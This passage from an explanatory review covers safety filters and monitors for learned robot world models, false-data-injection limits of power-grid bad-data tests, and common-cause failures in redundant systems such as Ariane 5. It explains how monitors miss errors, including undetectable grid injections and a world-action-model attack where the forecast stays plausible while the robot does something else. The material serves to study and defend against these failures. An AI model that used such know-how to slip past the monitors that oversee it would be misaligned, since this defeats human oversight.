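> *V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*) *ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min { *ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*ẑ*′) }

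With *γ* at 0.9999, for instance, each correction is almost the same as in the original equation.

Looking ahead can help a lot when the forecasts are good. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a minimum-distance rule would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged the problem at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share with a clean lift from 64% to 80%.

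Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy for the bag task. The demonstrations used a bag sealed from the inside, so the policy learned a grasp that empties an open bag. Without the filter, it frequently spilled about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, all but one of the runs that spilled any sweets lost less than 5% of them.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could use the equations of motion to calculate exactly which states were unsafe. The filter received only images and the car's heading, and it classified between 1 and 2% of the truly unsafe states as safe. The model in this test was trained on recordings that covered every available action. When they trained another model on recordings without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Accordingly,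 they say the filter assures that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

The missing right turns made the filter too cautious. A gap in the data can also make it too optimistic, and the maximum in the Bellman equation makes optimistic errors especially harmful. Suppose all five available actions lead to a spill. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for one of them, the maximum selects that one and the situation counts as safe. A wrongly pessimistic forecast matters only if it concerns the best action. Each value also depends on the value one step later, so an optimistic error spreads to the situations that lead up to it.

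### A car that jumps out of danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives a simple example of such an error. A simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the world model's training data never show it entering the rectangle. When the model forecast a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to somewhere safe. A safety value learned from these forecasts can therefore label the drive as safe. Liu and colleagues call such a confident but false prediction of safety a predictive safety illusion.

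Checking whether the predicted latent looks familiar would not catch the jump, because the model has put the car back in a familiar place. The step, meaning this latent combined with this action, is unfamiliar, so the paper's filter, UNISafe, checks that instead.

UNISafe estimates uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of small neural networks that start from different random weights and all learn to predict the next latent from the current one and the action. Training should bring their predictions together where the recordings contain many similar steps, but the predictions can still differ where the recordings contain none, so their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. UNISafe used ten networks for the car and five for a robot arm.

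Some disagreement-like spread comes from chance in the world rather than missing data, for example when a block could fall either way. Each network therefore predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one, and UNISafe calculates

> disagreement = *H*(all ranges pooled) − average *H*(each range)

where *H* is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a range is. If all the networks predict the same wide range, pooling changes nothing and the disagreement is zero. If they predict narrow ranges in different places, the pooled range is much wider than each of its parts and the disagreement is high.

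UNISafe treats a step with disagreement above a threshold *ε* as a failure, just like a collision. It also does this during training by replacing the margin with the smaller of *ℓ*(*z*) and a multiple of (*ε* − disagreement), so the safety value and the fallback policy both learn to avoid unfamiliar steps. UNISafe also describes a rule for stopping the robot if even the fallback action leads to high disagreement. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, a block of a new colour did not trigger this rule, but a drastic change in the camera image did.

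The threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. This limits false alarms by guaranteeing that familiar steps rarely exceed the threshold, but it can't guarantee that unfamiliar steps will exceed it, because the calibration data contain no examples of them.

The filter's performance depends heavily on the threshold. In a version of the car task where the recordings never entered the danger zone, the filter detected 95% of the unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but 43% at a threshold 0.3 higher. Another filter, which checked only whether the predicted latent looked familiar, detected 56%, which is consistent with many forecasts jumping back to familiar places.

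### What the ensemble bought, and what it shared

In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each method from 1,000 starting positions:

| | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block removed safely | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Unfinished | 1% | 1% | 8% |
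| Actions overridden | 0% | 7% | 38% |

UNISafe failed half as often as the unfiltered policy and removed the block safely more often than the plain filter. But it overrode five times as many actions as the plain filter and left more runs unfinished. A variant that did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing data failed slightly less often than UNISafe, in 18% of runs. However, it left 28% of runs unfinished and removed the block safely in only 54%. Separating the two sources of uncertainty therefore mainly helped the robot finish its task.

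One run in five still failed with UNISafe. The results don't show how many of these failures came from wrong forecasts to which the ensemble assigned low uncertainty, but the researchers acknowledge that such failures can happen.

The ensemble is a separate module, but it is less independent than it looks, because the researchers trained it on latents from the world model's encoder and on the same recordings. They chose this design over an ensemble of complete world models for practical reasons. A world model learns its latents and its dynamics together, so each copy would have to learn to predict latents that were still changing, and running several large models takes a lot of compute. But they concede that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty. The small networks could agree about a step that the world model predicts badly, or disagree about one that it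 predicts well.

An ensemble's disagreement can also fall during a long forecast even though the forecast is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained world models of the type UNISafe uses on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and started 50-step forecasts from both ordinary and unusual latents. They compared these with forecasts from a model that works directly on physical quantities such as joint angles. When that model started from an unusual state, its forecasts became unstable and its ensemble's disagreement rose. The latent models' forecasts instead tended to drift back towards familiar latents, where the ensemble agreed again although the forecast no longer matched what the same actions would have done in the simulator.

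The jumping car looks like an abrupt version of this drift. Berger and colleagues caution that their pictures of the drift are qualitative observations, not definitive findings. Still, the drift would be a serious problem for a monitor that checked uncertainty only at the end of a forecast, since the estimate could fall after the forecast had gone wrong. UNISafe should be less vulnerable, because the minimum in the Bellman equation preserves an alarm from any step. But the disagreement has to cross the threshold at some step to raise an alarm, and with a gradual drift it may never cross.

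### Five predictions that agree and are wrong

An ensemble is useful when the recordings lack a certain kind of step. Cao and Bansal examined a case where the step looks familiar but the world has changed. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement did not change noticeably when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. When they mapped the disagreement over different positions and headings, it was no higher inside the zone than outside.

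Suppose each of an ensemble's five members predicts that a car will travel 1.0 metre in the next second, but it actually travels 1.5 metres. The error is half a metre even though the disagreement between members is close to zero. If an obstacle stands 1.2 metres ahead, all five predictions place the car 20 centimetres short of it, but the car hits it.

Adding more members would probably not help. They would all learn from the same recordings, in which the car never moved this fast, and receive the same latent and action, which apparently did not reveal the change in grip. Disagreement among them measures how firmly the training data determine a forecast, but not whether those data still describe the road.

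### A safety value compared with itself

Cao and Bansal tested another filter on the same track, called ACoFi. It monitors the safety value instead of an ensemble. Before a step, a learned function *Q*(*z*, *a*) estimates the safety value of taking action *a*. After the step, the filter recalculates that value from the next latent and calls the result *R*. Its warning signal is

> max( *Q*(*z*, *a*) − *R*, 0 )

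The signal is positive if the situation turns out less safe than the estimate, and the filter then raises its safety threshold.

*R* uses the new observation in the next latent, but it also depends on the learned value function, so it is not purely a test against reality. On the slippery track, that function gives each position the value it would have if the car were still moving at its training speed. If *Q* was 0.40 before the step and the recalculated value is 0.45, the difference is negative and the warning signal is zero, even though the true value at the car's real speed could already be below zero.

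In the experiment, the signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone, because the recalculated values suggested that the car was becoming safer. The filter did not adapt, so the car crashed. Cao and Bansal conclude that the signal measures whether the value function is consistent with itself. The two numbers it compares can agree and both be wrong if they come from a function that learned from the wrong dynamics.

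### Measuring the prediction error

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the error of the last prediction. At every step it does the following:

1. The encoder infers the current latent *z* from the new observation. The filter measures how far *z* lies from *ẑ*, the latent that the dynamics model had predicted for this moment.
2. The filter adds this error to a list of past errors and chooses a radius large enough to cover most of them.
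3. The dynamics model predicts the next latent under the policy's proposed action. The filter treats every latent within the radius as possible. This is its uncertainty set.
4. The filter searches the set for the latent with the lowest safety value and applies the usual rule to that value.

Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.15. After a run of accurate predictions, the radius is small and the worst latent in the set might have a value of 0.35, so the policy continues. After some large errors, the radius grows and the worst value might drop to 0.1, so the fallback takes over.

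To choose the radius, the filter uses adaptive conformal inference, which keeps correcting itself instead of setting a threshold once as ordinary conformal calibration does. If *α* is the share of errors that may exceed the radius and *αₜ* is the current setting, the update is

> *αₜ*₊₁ = *αₜ* + *λ*(*α* − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and *λ* controls how fast the setting changes. Cao and Bansal used *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.05. The filter begins by covering about 80% of past errors. A miss lowers *αₜ* by 0.04, so the next radius covers about 84%. A step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four steps without a miss cancel out one miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near one in five.

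This balance holds even if the errors change unexpectedly, partly because the radius can become infinite after too many misses. An infinite radius is useless to a robot because it covers every possible latent, and the worst of these is always unsafe. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at a value from calibration runs. The filter starts at the cap, when it has little data, and can then become less conservative.

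With the cap, the guarantee is much weaker. For the settings used in the hardware experiments and a ten-second run of 150 steps, the formula allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 56% of the steps, and even this limit is guaranteed with a probability of only 75%. The guarantee also requires the run to resemble the calibration runs, and a run on a newly slippery track may not. It covers errors in the latent rather than collisions. The support for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

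On the slippery track, the measured error rose sharply as the car entered the zone. The uncertainty set expanded, and the fallback steered the car away from the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal then simulated an arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They also disturbed the model's timing by changing the duration of each prediction step or supplying old camera images. Their filter then had the highest success rate, although more runs went unfinished than under normal conditions. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled because its ensemble kept flagging situations as unfamiliar. The ensemble gave no warnings on the slippery track and many with the arm, so its disagreement can be too low in one task and too high in another.

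In 480 runs, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally failed, and counted how many of the failures each filter rescued. When someone's recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the plain latent filter rescued few throws, while UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. Each condition had 20 failed throws, so the difference is at most ten throws. The replayed movements also could not react to an intervention as a working policy would.

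The extra search more than doubled the computing time, to about 40 milliseconds per decision, which was still fast enough for the arm.

### How independent is the measured error?

Unlike the ensemble, this filter checks its last prediction against a new observation, so it has evidence of how that prediction turned out. But it compares two latents from the same world model rather than observing the car's position directly. If the encoder leaves out an obstacle, as in the maze, both latents can lack it and the error will be small.

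Since the encoder also reads the predicted latent, the prediction can influence the latent that the filter uses to check it. A small measured error therefore does not necessarily mean a small real one. Suppose the model predicts that the car has travelled 1.0 metre, but the camera image shows 1.5. An encoder that gave both equal weight would report 1.25, and the measured error would be 0.25 metres instead of 0.5. A real encoder is a neural network that does not average its inputs in a fixed ratio, and the sharp rise on the slippery track shows that the image still had considerable influence there.

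The filter also can't measure an error until it has occurred. The simulated car had room to slide before it reached the obstacle. If the slippery zone had begun right in front of the obstacle, the warning might have come too late. Some errors also appear only during certain manoeuvres. A robot rolling steadily over a wet floor may match its forecasts perfectly until it brakes and takes longer to stop than predicted. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it offers no formal safety guarantee.

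The filter's decision still depends on the old value function. The uncertainty set allows for an error in the next latent, but the value function scores each latent in the set as if the original dynamics held from then on. On the slippery track, the filter intervenes earlier because some latents in the set score as more dangerous, but it does not calculate the car's new stopping distance. The fallback policy also learned from the original model's forecasts.

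The method is more independent than an ensemble in one important respect, because new sensor readings can contradict the forecast. A separate speed sensor would be even more independent, because it could show that the car was moving at 1.5 times its expected speed without using the encoder. Someone would still have to work out what that speed meant for braking.

### When the forecast and the command do not match

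The filters so far predict what a proposed action will do. World-action models generate both a predicted future, often as video, and the robot's next commands. These two outputs don't have to match, so a monitor that approves the commands because the predicted future looks safe can approve unsafe commands. Li, Yang and Wang (2026) found in *BadWAM* that under attack the predicted future can remain plausible while the robot executes a different, failing action.

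A mismatch can also arise without an attacker. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) let two world-action models control simulated robots and compared each predicted future with what the camera showed after the robot had carried out the commands. The predictions usually matched better in successful attempts than in failed ones. The AUC, roughly the probability that a randomly chosen success matches better than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

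These figures are somewhat inflated, because Ruan and colleagues calculated them only for tasks where the forecast matched better in successes than in failures, on average. In other tasks, such as turning on a tap, it could match better in failures. In many of those failures, the robot had almost stopped moving. A motionless scene is easy to predict, so the forecast was accurate even though the robot was failing. In the wax experiment, a colour-image forecast could likewise be accurate but useless if the pan stays on the hot plate.

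Like Cao and Bansal's error measurement, the comparison comes after the robot has acted. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses this delay sensibly. A world-action model plans a long series of actions, and while the robot carries them out, a separate learned verifier checks whether the predicted future still fits the camera image, the remaining planned actions and the instruction. If it doesn't, the robot makes a new plan. In six real manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate by 13.33% compared with always executing 64 actions before planning again, and added 2.33 seconds to the completion time. These results don't establish safety, because a robot can complete a task unsafely.

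A safety monitor for such a model therefore has to read the command as well as the forecast. The latent filters of Nakamura and colleagues do this by putting the proposed action into the dynamics model before judging the outcome. The monitor should also read the command after every component that could change it. It could then check for a hazard such as excessive speed by comparing the commanded speed with a fixed limit, without using the forecast.

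## A power-grid check that shares the operator's model

The control centre of an electricity grid depends on a model too. Meters report power flows and voltages, and a program fits a model of the network to these readings to estimate the grid's condition. Operators use the estimate to plan how much each power station should generate and to check whether the grid could keep running if it lost a line. The program also runs a bad-data test, which raises an alarm if the readings fit the model poorly.

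Like Cao and Bansal's use of prediction error, this test compares sensor data with the values a model predicts. But the grid's model is a set of known equations rather than a neural network, so engineers can prove which errors the test will miss and calculate which meters would have to be trustworthy to expose them.

### Fitting a state to the readings

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at each point rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, but different points are slightly out of step. A point's phase angle measures how far ahead or behind it is. Power flows along a line from the point that is ahead to the one that is behind, and in a common simplification the flow is proportional to the difference between their angles. Engineers call this simplification the DC power flow model, although it describes alternating current.

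Consider a triangle of three substations joined by three identical lines. Only differences between angles matter, so we can set the angle at one substation, the reference, to zero. The angles at the other two, *x*₁ and *x*₂, make up the state. Meter 1 measures the flow from the first substation to the reference, meter 2 the flow from the second to the reference, and meter 3 the flow from the first to the second. In convenient units, the meters should read *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. In matrix form, with semicolons between the rows:

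> *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *H* = [1 0; 0 1; 1 −1]

Here *z* is the list of readings, *e* is the list of meter errors, and each row of *H* describes one meter. A real grid has *m* meters and *n* unknown state variables, while the triangle has three meters and two unknowns.

Because the readings contain small errors, the program looks for the state *x̂* that fits them best. It minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the readings and *Hx̂*, and gives accurate meters more weight. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the solution as

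> *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

where *W* is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights. Readings of (3, 1, 2) fit the state (3, 1) exactly. Meters 1 and 2 would be enough to calculate that state, but any pair of readings from them would fit some state perfectly, so the program would have nothing to check. The third meter makes a test possible.

### The bad-data test

The residual is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state implies, *z* − *Hx̂*. The test raises an alarm if the residual's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold *τ*.

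If meter 3 reads 3 instead of 2, the readings are (3, 1, 3), and no state fits them exactly. With equal weights, the best fit is about (3.33, 0.67), which implies readings of 3.33, 0.67 and 2.67. Each reading differs from its implied value by a third, so the length of the residual is √(3 × 1/9), or about 0.58.

Whether 0.58 is large depends on how accurate the meters are. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared residual divided by the error variance follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Engineers can use this to set *τ* for the false-alarm rate they will accept. The triangle has one degree of freedom, so a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations. If the meters' standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.2 and the readings (3, 1, 3) set off the alarm. If it is 0.5, the threshold is almost 1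 and the same readings pass.

An alarm does not always show what went wrong. The readings (3, 1, 3) could come from the state (3, 1) with meter 3 reading one too high, or from the state (4, 1) with meter 1 reading one too low. All three meters could also be accurate and the model wrong, if the line between the first two substations carries 1.5 times as much power for a given angle difference as *H* assumes.

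In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) write that residual tests are still the main way to detect bad readings in practical grid operation, and that the chi-squared version is the most widely used.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that some errors of any size pass this test. Take any list *c* of *n* numbers, and suppose that the readings contain an extra error equal to *Hc*. The estimate then shifts by exactly *c*, and the residual stays the same. The proof takes two lines:

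> new estimate = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*
>
> new residual = *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The first line works because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹ cancels the *H*ᵀ*WH* in front of *c*. In the second line, the error in the readings cancels the error in the estimate. If the original readings pass the test, the altered readings pass too, so a stricter threshold does not help.

In the triangle, if *c* = (1, 0), then *Hc* = (1, 0, 1), and the readings change from (3, 1, 2) to (4, 1, 3). These fit the state (4, 1) exactly, just as the original readings fit (3, 1). A grid that is really in the state (4, 1) would produce the same readings, so any test that uses only these readings and this model must return the same result in both cases, as with the paired scenes in the maze.

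Before 2009, engineers had already developed methods for several bad readings that interact. One method selects suspicious readings by the size of their residuals and then tests each of them, and another uses combinatorial optimization to identify several bad readings together. But Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that all these methods use the same residual test to decide whether anything is wrong. An error of the form *Hc* doesn't set off that test, so none of the methods is used to look for it.

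Independent faults are very unlikely to combine into such an error, because the wrong readings have to match each other. But a single cause can make them match. If meters 1 and 3, which are both at the first substation, sent their signals through one faulty converter that added 1 to each, the error would be (1, 0, 1), the undetectable one above. This would be an ordinary common-cause failure, whereas Liu, Ning and Reiter were concerned with deliberate falsification. The theorem does not depend on why the readings are wrong, though, and *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026) also lists faults and misconfigurations among the causes of bad readings.

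### Which meters must be trustworthy

Now suppose engineers can guarantee that meter 1 is accurate. If an error adds 1 to meter 3 but cannot change meter 1, the readings are (3, 1, 3). The residual is again 0.58, and accurate meters would reveal the problem.

One trusted meter isn't enough, though. With *c* = (0, 1), the error *Hc* is (0, 1, −1), which leaves meter 1 unchanged. The readings become (3, 2, 1) and fit the state (3, 2) exactly. Meter 1 is still correct, but the estimate of the second angle is wrong by 1.

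Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed how much protection is necessary. Write *H*ₚ for the rows of *H* that belong to the trusted meters. An undetectable error must leave every trusted reading unchanged, so it has to satisfy

> *H*ₚ*c* = 0

If the trusted meters alone can determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, and no undetectable error remains. If they can't, some nonzero *c* also satisfies the equation, and the estimate can be wrong by that amount without changing the residual. Protecting a smallest set of meters that determines the whole state is therefore necessary and sufficient to rule out undetectable errors. Bobba and colleagues call this a set of basic measurements, and it contains exactly *n* meters, one for each unknown variable.

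In the triangle, trusting any two of the three meters is enough. But if engineers add a fourth meter that measures the same flow as meter 1 and trust only those two, they still have no protected information about the second angle. Meter 3 on its own protects neither angle. An error that raises both angles by 1 leaves their difference unchanged, so the readings (4, 2, 2) would pass.

The result implies that any set of trusted meters good enough to rule out undetectable errors could also estimate the state on its own. The other meters still improve accuracy and help detect random faults, but they can't reduce the amount of trusted evidence needed for full protection.

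The guarantee also covers only errors that leave the residual unchanged. With a threshold of 0.2, an error of 0.3 in meter 3 gives a residual of about 0.17 and passes, even if meters 1 and 2 are trustworthy. The threshold limits how large such errors can be, whereas an error of the form *Hc* can be any size and still pass.

### What protection costs

A large grid can have several hundred unknown state variables, so protecting all of them may be expensive. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, studied how to protect only the most important ones. They proved that a set of trusted meters protects a chosen group of variables if and only if those meters alone determine the group's values. In the triangle, meter 1 protects the first angle but not the second.

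They then calculated the smallest number of trusted meters for a standard test network with 57 buses, the engineers' term for the points where lines meet. It has 56 unknown angles and 80 meters. For each group size, they averaged the results for 50 random groups:

| Angles to protect | Trusted meters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 29 | 40.7 |
| 39 | 46.2 |
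| 49 | 51.8 |

Protecting the first angle takes almost nine meters because a flow meter records only the difference between two angles. To determine the angle at a distant bus, the trusted meters have to form an unbroken chain back to the reference. That chain also protects the buses along the way, so each additional angle takes fewer meters. Protecting all 56 angles takes 56 meters.

The smallest set of meters that protects the whole grid is easy to find, but Bi and Zhang show that finding the smallest set for part of the grid is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large network. They projected that an exact solution for a 300-bus network would take more than five days on their computer. An approximate method took seconds, and at its best setting it needed about one meter more than the optimum in the 57-bus tests.

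Protecting meters in a random order could leave many angles exposed until late in a long installation programme, so Bi and Zhang's method can also extend an existing chain step by step. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) analyses the less demanding goal of protecting enough meters that any undetectable error must involve at least a chosen number of readings. This makes such an error harder to produce but does not rule it out.

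### Measuring the angle directly

A phasor measurement unit directly measures the voltage and its phase angle at one bus, and uses GPS time so that angles measured far apart can be compared. Bi and Zhang treat a trusted unit as a trusted meter between its bus and the reference, which normally has its own unit. One such unit can therefore replace a long chain of flow meters. Bobba and colleagues also considered protected meters and independent checks on selected state variables.

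Measuring an angle directly has another advantage, which the counting rule does not show. A phasor unit measures the angle without using any figure for the line, so it is independent of the grid model as well as of the other meters. Converting a flow meter's reading into an angle requires the model, even if the meter is trusted. If meter 1 correctly reads 3 but its line carries 1.5 times as much power per unit of angle as the model assumes, the true angle is 2, not the estimated 3.

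In 2013, Bi and Zhang wrote that too few units were available to determine the state of a whole grid. In *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) aim for less than full coverage. They accept some undetectable errors, but place trusted units so that none of these errors can lead the operator to choose a generation plan that overloads a line until it disconnects. In a 118-bus test network, this required 71% fewer units than full coverage. This reduction is possible because the placement protects only against outages caused by overload. The analysis also assumes that only a limited number of lines have been disconnected beforehand.

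As with the fiber defect of a latent filter, the important measure is the severity of the worst state that agrees with the trusted readings. Ambiguity about the true state may be acceptable if it never leads to an outage.

Phasor units still share a timing source. *Hidden Attacks on Power Grid* (2014) notes that they rely on civilian GPS signals. In a 50-hertz grid, one cycle of 360 degrees takes 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. If every unit's clock is wrong by the same amount, the differences between their angles remain correct. If a bad signal affects only the units in one region, the differences between their angles and those measured elsewhere are wrong, even though the units in that region may agree perfectly with each other.

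The idea of adding a few trusted measurements also applies beyond electricity grids. In *‘Known Secure Sensor Measurements’ for Critical Infrastructure Systems*, McQueen and Giani (2011) proposed using trusted physical measurements of an industrial process to detect when its reported state is false. They intended the method for upgrades of existing plants as well as for new ones, but described their work as a first investigation.

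### What the proof assumes

The theorem uses a linear model, but with the full equations for alternating current, readings follow *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, where *h* is a nonlinear function of voltages and angles. Undetectable errors still exist, because an error can make the readings exactly match what *h* gives for some other state, and the residual is then zero. But the error needed to do this now depends on the grid's present state, so a fixed error *Hc* that passes at one moment may cause an alarm at another.

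Xiao and Weng describe both cases geometrically. The residual measures how far the readings lie from the set of all physically consistent readings. In the triangle, this set is the plane where the first reading equals the sum of the other two. In the full model, it is a curved surface. A change in the readings increases the residual only if it moves them away from the surface, and this holds for any test based on that distance.

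Bi and Zhang's rule for choosing meters still works with the full equations if only the estimated phase angles are wrong. If the estimated voltages can also be wrong, they say the chosen meters may still give protection but may no longer be the cheapest set.

Undetectable errors can occur whether or not anyone knows the grid's configuration, as the example of the faulty converter shows. In Liu, Ning and Reiter's analysis, a person needs to know the configuration to construct such an error deliberately, and they say this information is generally hard to obtain. Keeping *H* secret might therefore make deliberate errors less likely, but it wouldn't remove the test's limitation.

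The proof also doesn't require *H* to be correct, since the program uses its own *H* both to estimate the state and to judge the fit. A wrong *H* often causes an alarm, as it did for the line that carried 1.5 times the expected power. However, if the first two angles both equal 3, no power flows along that line, so the readings are (3, 3, 0) whatever the line's properties, and the residual stays zero until the angles differ.

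All of this concerns readings from a single moment. Past readings can provide extra evidence, because a sudden jump in an angle may be suspicious even if the new readings fit the model perfectly. Xiao and Weng therefore treat methods that use past readings as distinct from residual tests. A false change that imitates normal variation could presumably still pass both.

### What carries over to learned models

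The closest proof for a learned model concerns autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. Many anomaly detectors raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from all its training data.

Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 1 and 5. A linear autoencoder can compress each pair to one number and reconstruct it without error. It will also reconstruct (100, 100) without error, although this is far outside the training data, but it will make an error on (3, 4), even though both numbers are within the training range. Reconstruction is exact only when the input lies on the line the autoencoder has learned. That line corresponds to the plane of consistent readings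 in the triangle.

Most modern autoencoders are nonlinear. For these, Bouman and Heskes have a proof only for a simple constructed case much like this one, but networks in their experiments also reconstructed anomalies well. Their results show that reconstruction error can fail as an alarm, but don't show that every nonlinear autoencoder has large regions where it fails.

The comparison with the grid is even looser for a world model. An alarm based on prediction error can also miss a false latent that agrees with the forecast, but no formula like *Hc* describes all such errors. A world model also forecasts over time, so a false latent may have to stay consistent for many steps, which could make some errors easier to detect than in a single set of grid readings.

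The protection rule is even harder to transfer to neural networks. Grid engineers can check whether the trusted rows of *H* determine the state, but the developer of a neural network has no such matrix for the whole model, and usually no agreed list of state variables for it to cover. Tests such as the paired scenes in the maze can reveal particular gaps, but they can't show that no others exist.

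Bi and Zhang's narrower condition is more useful here because it applies to one quantity at a time. A robot's designer can check whether the trusted sensors determine a particular distance or speed without the world model. A working rangefinder can determine the distance to a wall, much as a phasor unit determines the angle at one bus.

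## Duplicates and separately written programs that failed together

Rangefinders break, so a designer who relies on one may want to fit two. Engineers call each of them a channel, and a channel can also be a computer or a whole safety monitor. Suppose each channel fails once in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system needs it. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail on the same demand is

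> 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A thousandfold improvement is a lot to get from one extra part, but it requires that nothing can disable both channels at once.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for common causes. It assumes that a share *β* of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both channels, and that the other failures are independent. If one channel fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability

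> *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* at 0.001 and *β* at 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The channels fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost all of these joint failures come from the common cause. A third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because in the basic model the common cause disables every channel. Even with *β* at 0.1%, the channels fail together twice as often as independent channels would.

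The model doesn't include the causes of *β*. Engineers can look for a shared power supply or a pipe that might flood both computers. A design mistake is harder to find because every copy contains it and works until conditions trigger the mistake.

### Two copies of one program

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One unit was active and the other ran beside it as a back-up, with identical hardware and software. The main computer would switch to the back-up if it detected that the active unit had failed.

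Both units ran a calculation that aligned their instruments before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from the earlier Ariane 4, where this had allowed the launch team to restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. One step converted a 64-bit number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert and caused an error. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind.

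The back-up unit shut down first. The active unit shut down in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Both units experienced the same motion and ran the same instructions, so *β* was effectively 100% for this fault. The back-up would have been useful if a gyroscope in the active unit had worn out. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware is faulty and the spare is healthy. Here both units' hardware was healthy, and the Board suggested they could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

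The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A second team writing its own software from that specification might have made the same assumption.

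The tests had a similar gap, because simulations of the complete flight used software modules in place of the real inertial units. The project had planned to include the real units but reversed that decision in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

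Sensors of the same type can also fail together without any mistake in software. An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall. The Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure this angle, and automatic protections that keep the pilot from raising the nose too far.

On 27 November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. They were carrying out checks before XL Airways Germany returned the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the investigation by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, where both authors worked. Three days before the flight, somebody had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the cruise.

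Albright (2016) reproduces the BEA's findings in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*. The two sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal values for cruising flight, and they agreed, so the aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning. They agreed because the same rinse had wetted both sensors, and both froze while the aircraft was flying at a nearly constant angle.

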